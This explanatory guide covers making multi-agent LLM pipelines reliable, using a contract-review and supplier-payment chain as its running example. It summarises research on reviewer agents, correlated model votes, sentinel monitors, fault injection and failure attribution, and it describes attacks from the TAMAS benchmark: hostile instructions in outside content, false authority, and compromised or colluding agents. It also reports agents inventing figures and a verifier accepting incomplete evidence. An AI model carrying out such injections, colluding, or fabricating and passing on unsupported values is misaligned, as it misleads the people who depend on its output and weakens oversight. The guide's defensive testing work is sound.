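The experiments used older checking models and a knowledge base the researchers built themselves, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. A company with incomplete records should expect more claims to stay yellow.

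### Slack's security investigations

The messaging company Slack uses a team of agents to investigate security alerts. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes the first version, from May 2025, as a prompt of about 300 words. Results varied widely, and the model sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion even though the prompt told it to question its evidence. Slack then split the work into separate model calls, each with one purpose and a fixed output format, and found the behaviour much more predictable. The engineers warn that answers in a fixed format can still contain hallucinations.

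In the current design, a Director agent asks questions, four Expert agents search different kinds of data, and a Critic agent reviews what they find. The Experts run on the cheapest models, the Critic on a stronger one and the Director on the most expensive.

An investigation can take hundreds of model calls and produce megabytes of output. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, published in April 2026, the system passes no message history from one agent call to the next. Agents work from three shared records instead:

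- **The Journal** contains the Director's notes, sorted into decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses.
- **The Review** gives each Expert's finding a credibility score from 0 to 1.
- **The Timeline** combines the credible findings in order of time and lists up to three important gaps.

This separation helps prevent agents from mistaking a guess for a fact, because a hypothesis in the Journal is still labeled as a hypothesis when another agent reads it.

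Every finding must cite the tool call behind it. The Critic starts with a summary and can then open the cited call, see the exact data it returned, and check which tools the Expert had. This lets it notice when an Expert searched the wrong field, which it could not learn from the finding alone. In one investigation, an Expert judged that login credentials were handled securely, but the Critic noticed a credential exposed in a command. The Director redirected the investigation, and Slack referred the problem to the team responsible.

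Of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 37.7% trustworthy, 25.4% highly plausible, 11.1% plausible, 10.4% speculative and 15.4% misguided, meaning they had no evidence or misinterpreted it. These ratings show how much the Critic filters out but not how accurate it is, because Slack doesn't report how often people agreed with them.

Slack acknowledges that a model reviewing other models may give false assurance. To guard against this, it uses a stronger model for the Critic, narrow instructions, and a separate task of building a consistent Timeline. Slack argues that a hallucination can survive the Timeline task only if it fits the evidence better than any real observation that competes with it. But for some hallucinations, there is no competing observation. For example, if no Expert looked up who logged in at 09:29, an invented name could fit the Timeline perfectly.

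### Reviewers, votes and monitors

A reviewer is most useful when it can consult evidence that the first agent misread or never saw. Slack's Critic can consult such evidence, but an agent that only rereads its own message can't. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, self-review worked fairly well against plainly worded false claims, but it kept the final result uncorrupted in at most 5.8% of runs when the claims were presented as company policy.

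Review can even make answers less accurate. In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang planted errors in one agent of a group that debated exam questions. With GPT-4o, the group answered 70.2% of the questions correctly without a defence, 45.2% with an earlier reviewing method called Challenger, and 38.6% with another called Inspector. On maths problems, Challenger helped slightly and Inspector made almost no difference. Builders should therefore measure a chain's accuracy with and without a reviewer before relying on the reviewer.

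**Voting.** Asking several models seems safer than asking one, but models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one text supported, contradicted or left open another. This is close to the question a claim checker has to answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

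Here $n$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that above about 2.6.

On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of the questions, so a clear contract clause should be easier.

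Newer models don't remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) judged which of two answers was better. The models were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

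Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate on that test, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a second test, where the leading models were weaker, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Diversity is therefore worth adding mainly when no single model is clearly reliable.

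Voting can't help if all the models receive the same incomplete input. Three models that lack the amendment will all report the old price cap, even if different companies built them. Giving one of them a different source, such as recent invoices, would add more independence than adding a fourth model with the same pages.

A monitoring agent watches messages across the whole system instead of reviewing one agent's work. It can intercept messages before delivery, which delays them, or receive copies and raise an alert afterwards. An alert after delivery may be enough for a draft but could come too late to stop a bank transfer.

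Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a monitor on 1,000 invented messages, half of them attacks. Simple text rules caught 130 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages. The model Gemma 4 12B caught 419 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 harmless messages. Gemma did worst on hallucinations, catching 68 of 100, while the rules caught none. It judged hallucinations from its own knowledge, which would not include the terms of a private contract.

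The rules took less than a thousandth of a second per message, and Gemma took about nine seconds on a laptop. Accepting a flag from either one added 27 false alarms and caught no more attacks than Gemma alone. It worked better to let only the two most precise rules flag messages without Gemma, and to have Gemma check the rest. This was as accurate as using Gemma alone, and Gemma didn't have to check 89 of the 1,000 messages.

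GUARDIAN looks for agents whose answers or connections don't fit the group's pattern and removes the most unusual one after each round. In the debate on exam questions, it raised accuracy from 70.2% to 81.5%, but DyLAN, a framework with no dedicated defence, reached 80.1%. Between 8% and 31% of the agents it removed were sound, depending on the task and type of error. These tests used older models. The method also needs several agents working on the same question, and the contract chain has only one reader.

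### Accept, retry, ask or stop

The right response to a failed check depends on whether the next action can be undone.

| Result of the checks | Next action can be undone | Next action can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | Accept | Accept if a separate record confirms the value, otherwise ask a person |
| Records are missing or cut off | Accept the finished ones and retry the rest | Retry, and do nothing that depends on the missing ones |
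| The source doesn't support a claim | Return it once, then pass it on as unconfirmed | Return it once, then ask a person |
| Two sources or reviewers disagree | Pass on both values with a label | Ask a person |
| A stop label applies | Continue the draft and keep the label | Stop until the responsible person clears it |
| A signature doesn't match | Discard the message and request a new one | Stop and alert a person |
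| The retry budget is used up | Mark the item "not processed" and continue | Stop |

A retry should change something, such as the number of contracts in the call or the evidence included with them. When the system asks a person, it should show the claim, the quotation and the cited page together so the person doesn't have to read the whole contract.

A simple estimate can help decide when a person's time is worth the cost. If $p$ is the chance that a value is wrong, $L$ the loss if nobody catches it and $c$ the cost of a human check that would catch it, the check pays for itself when

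$$pL > c$$

Suppose a check costs $5. If an unwanted renewal would cost $2,000, the check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.25%. If the same error in a draft would cost $50 to fix, the threshold is 10%. The unanimous panels in Kohli's test were wrong 9.1% of the time. At that error rate, a unanimous vote would be good enough to skip the check on the draft, but far from good enough to skip it on the renewal.

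## Testing a chain and tracing a failure to its source

Whether a human check is worthwhile depends on how often the chain goes wrong, and a builder can measure that only by running it. The usual method is fault injection, in which the builder runs the chain on contracts whose terms are already known, introduces one fault at a time and records what happens. The records also make it easier to trace a real failure later.

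### Six faults for the contract chain

The first runs should contain no deliberate fault. If the chain processes 50 batches of contracts this way and gets 45 right, the five failures come from existing weaknesses, and the builder shouldn't blame them on a fault introduced later. Zhou and colleagues paired each damaged run with a clean run of the same task and counted losses only where the clean run had succeeded. By this measure, a fault that spoils 18 of the 45 good batches causes a 40% loss.

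The builder then repeats the same batches with one fault per run, using a simulated bank:

| Fault | How to introduce it | What the chain should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut document | Remove the page with the notice period from one contract, without a notice | Report the period as "not stated" |
| Empty reply | Replace the reader agent's answer with an empty one and a normal stop reason | Mark the batch as incomplete and retry |
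| Oversized reply | Have the price portal return 32,000 tokens instead of 3,000 | Refuse the text or stay within budget, and keep the other suppliers' terms |
| Repeated timeouts | Make the portal time out on every request | Stop at the retry limit and mark the supplier "not processed" |
| One false figure | Change a notice period from 30 to 90 days after the reader has written it | Catch the mismatch with the quoted clause |
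| Forced compaction | Shorten the payment agent's history just before it pays a supplier with new bank details | Hold the payment until the user confirms |

Five measurements are worth recording for every run:

- **Task success:** whether the decision was right and the evidence for it arrived. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted it anyway. The final answer still matched the expected one, so a test that compared only answers would have missed the failure.
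- **Silent failure:** whether the chain produced a wrong result without an error, an alert or a hold.
- **Agents affected:** how many agents relied on the damaged content.
- **Tokens used:** the total, compared with the clean run of the same batch.
- **Time to detection:** how long the first warning took, and whether it came before the payment.

The builder also has to confirm that each fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts occurred in 99% of the trials meant to contain them, but two faults tied to particular tools occurred in only 71% and 74%. If a fault takes effect in 71 of 100 runs and half of those 71 fail, dividing the failures by 100 gives a failure rate of about 36% instead of the true 50%.

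Clean runs should pass through the same test software as runs with faults, with the software set to change nothing. Otherwise, a delay from the test software could look like an effect of the fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) includes a "null injector" for this purpose. When comparing two versions of a chain, both should face the same faults at the same points. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by reusing random seeds.

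### Silent failures and crashes

A chain that rarely crashes can still be more dangerous than one that crashes often. In this made-up comparison, Chain B is the same as Chain A, except that a developer has set the harness to repair broken data and carry on. A crash costs $20 in staff time, and a silent failure leads to an unwanted $2,000 renewal.

| Result of 1,000 runs | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
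| Correct | 900 | 960 |
| Crash or alert | 95 | 10 |
| Silent failure | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of crashes | $1,900 | $200 |
| Cost of silent failures | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost | $11,900 | $60,200 |

Chain B crashes far less often and gets more batches right, but its failures cost about five times as much. Of the 85 runs that no longer crash, 60 give a correct result and 25 give a wrong one without warning. A builder who tracked only crashes, or only the success rate, would have approved the change.

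The type of fault largely determines whether anyone notices it. Zhou and colleagues found no silent failures when the last handoff never arrived or missed its deadline, because the workflow detected that something was missing. When the message arrived with altered content, 26.3% of the failures were silent, and the rate was far higher for partial messages. The project page for AgentChaos, a tool that alters models' replies, similarly reports that truncated and empty replies spread silently and that the most severe faults were not the most harmful (*agentchaos sdk*, 2026).

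Faults that raise no error are also harder to fix. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) gave agents faulty tool replies and tested remedies. For the weakest agent, adding retries raised success on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, success stayed at about 30–40% whatever the remedy. Retries help when the agent knows it has no answer, but they don't correct a wrong answer that looks normal.

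### How many runs a low failure rate needs

Fifty runs without a failure may sound reassuring, but they rule out only failure rates above about 6%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting $n$ runs in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 299$$

The claim therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to 473. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real work, so repeating one easy batch 300 times wouldn't be enough. The reader takes in 176,000 tokens for a batch of eight contracts, so at $10 per million tokens, its input alone would cost about $530 for 300 runs.

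Each fault needs its own test runs, because a chain that handles timeouts well may still fail on a truncated document. A sensible plan might be 300 runs each for the clean chain and every fault that could lead to a wrong payment, and perhaps 50 for each of the other faults.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that simulations can underestimate failures in real use and suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of three, a builder who wants a real failure rate below 1% has to show a rate below 0.33% in testing, which takes about 900 runs without a failure.

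They also argue that repeating ordinary runs is a poor way to find rare failures and deliberately disturbing the system works better. Changing a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so earlier runs are not evidence about the new version.

### What existing tests cover

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The benchmark has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks. Its six attacks are:

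- hostile instructions in the user's request
- hostile instructions in outside content
- false claims of authority
- a compromised agent that disrupts the work
- agents that collude
- agents that contradict each other

Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models and found that hostile instructions in outside content succeeded, on average, in 27.4% of cases when a central agent directed the work and 56.4% when agents took turns in a fixed order. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the rates may not apply to current systems. The researchers did not test any defences.

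None of the six attacks overflows an agent's context or tries to exhaust resources. The compromised-agent attack comes closest, since the agent may return false results or none, as an agent whose context has overflowed might. This attack succeeded in 44% to 47% of cases on average in the three layouts built with the AutoGen framework.

TAMAS also shows why tests should include runs without an attack. In those runs, GPT-4o made 79% of the required tool calls when a central agent was in charge but only 49% when agents took fixed turns. A weak team can therefore appear secure because it fails to carry out the attacker's task, so TAMAS records refusals separately from failed attempts.

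In broader guidance from the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. The contract chain could begin with invented contracts, then process old contracts with a simulated bank, then handle a few real suppliers while a person approves every payment. Full use, with monitoring, would come last. The chain can look safer in the third stage than it would be in full use, because supervisors may correct problems before anyone records them.

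One of their examples closely resembles the false-figure test. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials and book transport for the larger number. Testers plant this error in an isolated copy of the system, calculate what the mistake would cost, and time how long a manager takes to trace it to the original chart.

The guide doesn't list overflow among its six main failure modes, but it notes that agents may forget instructions as the context window fills. It suggests testing agents at several context lengths and gives an example of varying the window limit to see how communication suffers.

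The benchmark AgentChaosBench includes a fault called context overflow. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications. For context overflow, they added an oversized reply to the model's context and required the resulting output to be more than 1.3 times its normal size. The input doesn't have to exceed the model's context window, so the test can't establish what a service does when that limit is reached.

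None of the ten faults is a forced compaction. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also leaves memory faults to future work. A builder will probably have to write the compaction test, using the earlier experiments on lost rules as a model.

### Finding the first wrong message

Suppose the company renews its contract with supplier S-031 because the chain recorded a notice period of 90 days instead of 30. To find out why, a developer needs more than the agents' answers:

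| Record to save | What a developer can find in it |
|---|---|
| The full input of every call, exactly as sent | A page, rule or message that the harness left out |
| Stop reasons and token counts | An answer that hit a limit, or an input that the service shortened |
| Raw tool replies | Wrong or outdated information from outside |
| The history before compaction and the summary after it | A fact or restriction that the summary omitted |
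| Each handoff as sent and as received | A change on the way |
| Model version, settings and instructions | A difference from earlier runs |

The developer works backwards from the payment agent. The recommendation, the analyst's comparison and the reader's table all give 90 days. The reader's saved input is missing page 31, which contains the notice clause, so the reader made up a figure.

If the company had saved only the answers, the reader would appear to have misread the contract, and the company might switch to a better model while the harness kept dropping pages. These records contain supplier prices and bank details, so the company also needs to control who can open them and how long it keeps them.

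The developer can confirm the diagnosis by restoring page 31, leaving everything else unchanged and running the chain again from that point. One replay isn't enough, because the models' output varies from run to run. If nine of ten replays without the page lead to the wrong renewal and none of ten with it do, the missing page almost certainly caused the error.

Mazumder and Lia's tool reuses recorded tool replies as long as the agent repeats the recorded calls, then switches to live tools once the agent does something different. In the contract chain, any live payment call would have to go to the simulated bank.

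The developer should also check whether the chain had a later chance to correct itself. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same result even though the agent saw contradictory evidence in only one of them. If the analyst opened the contract and saw 30 days, it needs better instructions for resolving conflicts. If it never had access to the contract, those instructions wouldn't help.

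Researchers define the source of a failure in slightly different ways. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, which here is the missing page. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a verifier was supposed to catch the wrong figure and didn't, the paper attributes the failure to the verifier. A repair has to address both places, so that the harness stops dropping pages and the verifier catches the next invented figure.

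Sorting traced failures into categories helps a team decide what to fix first. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Requiring the reader to enter a number when the contract gives none is a design failure. If the analyst ignores the reader's warning about an unclear clause, the failure is misalignment between agents. Approving a record without opening the cited page is a verification failure. A fourth category for faults in outside tools and services would keep the team from mistaking a portal timeout for an agent's error.

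### How well AI can find the cause

Automatic failure attribution uses software, usually a language model, to read the record of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this task, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains what the agents wrote in 184 failed runs, but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues report that methods tested on this benchmark identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in only about 13%. They also found that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

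Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool records and system settings. An AI agent that could search these records performed as follows when it also knew the correct answer to the original task:

| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and replay | 67% | 33% |

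Saving the inputs and settings helped much more than replay, which is a good reason to record them before anything goes wrong. Without the correct answer, the best scores fell to 61% and 28%. A company investigating a real failure may also lack the correct answer, although it often knows at least that a payment was wrong.

Early errors can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, the software found the right step for 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those that began in the last third. The reader works at the start of the contract chain, so its mistakes may be among the hardest to trace. The experts who labelled the data also disagreed on some steps, so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

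The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but papers from later in 2026 still describe the problem as unsolved. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) says that even the strongest models have limited accuracy, and *DCFA* notes that existing methods get worse on long records.

Identifying the type of fault is also difficult. On AgentChaosBench, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It recognised obvious tool errors almost every time, but in the 25 runs with overflow, it never listed overflow among its top three guesses. On its project page, AgentChaos reports 4.3% accuracy in diagnosing truncation.

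Comparing a failed run with a clean one makes the fault much easier to identify. When Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a clean run of the same task, the share of overflow cases in which it listed the right fault rose by 55 percentage points. The clean runs from the test plan can also be used for this comparison.

The records can overflow the context window of the model that reads them. The median run on AgentChaosBench was about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000. Shortening each step to one line with its name, duration, size and status cut the cost of diagnosing all 275 runs from $16.45 to $1.91, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained about as accurate. A builder should still keep the full records, because the one-line summaries wouldn't show that page 31 was missing.

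For now, ordinary code should make the first pass. It can flag an unexpected stop reason, a mismatch in token counts, a missing supplier or a reply much larger than usual. A model can then suggest where to look in the remaining cases, and a person can confirm the suggestion by replay.

### Repairing the damage

Fixing the harness doesn't remove the wrong figure from outputs the chain has already produced. The company should first stop any payment or renewal that depends on that figure, then quarantine the affected outputs so no agent can read them. For S-031, these include the reader's record, the analyst's comparison and the recommendation. The wrong figure may have changed other suppliers' rankings in the comparison, so correcting one line there would not be enough.

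The next step is to rebuild from the last verified state. The reader's records for the other seven suppliers can stay if their quotations still match the contracts and no later amendment changes them. The reader processes S-031 again with page 31 included, and the analyst and writer redo their work from the corrected table. They should start with fresh histories, since the old ones still contain the 90-day figure. Before repeating any payment, the harness must check with the bank whether the first one went through.

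Rebuilding works only if the chain can still get the correct information. In one set of Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents lost a tool result while using a website. In 82 of 110 runs, the agents later received another copy, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without one failed. The company should therefore keep the original contracts somewhere that the agents can read but not change.

Stored memory needs a separate search, because one leftover copy can bring the error back. The wrong notice period may remain in the reader's notes, a compaction summary or a saved answer from an earlier session. Searching for "90 days" would miss "three months" and return many correct entries for other suppliers, so it is better to search by supplier code as well. Replacing the wrong entry with the correct figure and its source is safer than deleting it, because an agent that finds an empty field may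 guess again.

The builder can run a final test for copies that the search missed by starting a new session without page 31 and asking for S-031's notice period. The right answer is "not stated". If the chain answers "90 days", the saved input will show whether the figure came from memory or the model guessed it again. The builder should then add the failed batch to the regular tests, to catch the same fault if a later change to the harness brings it back.
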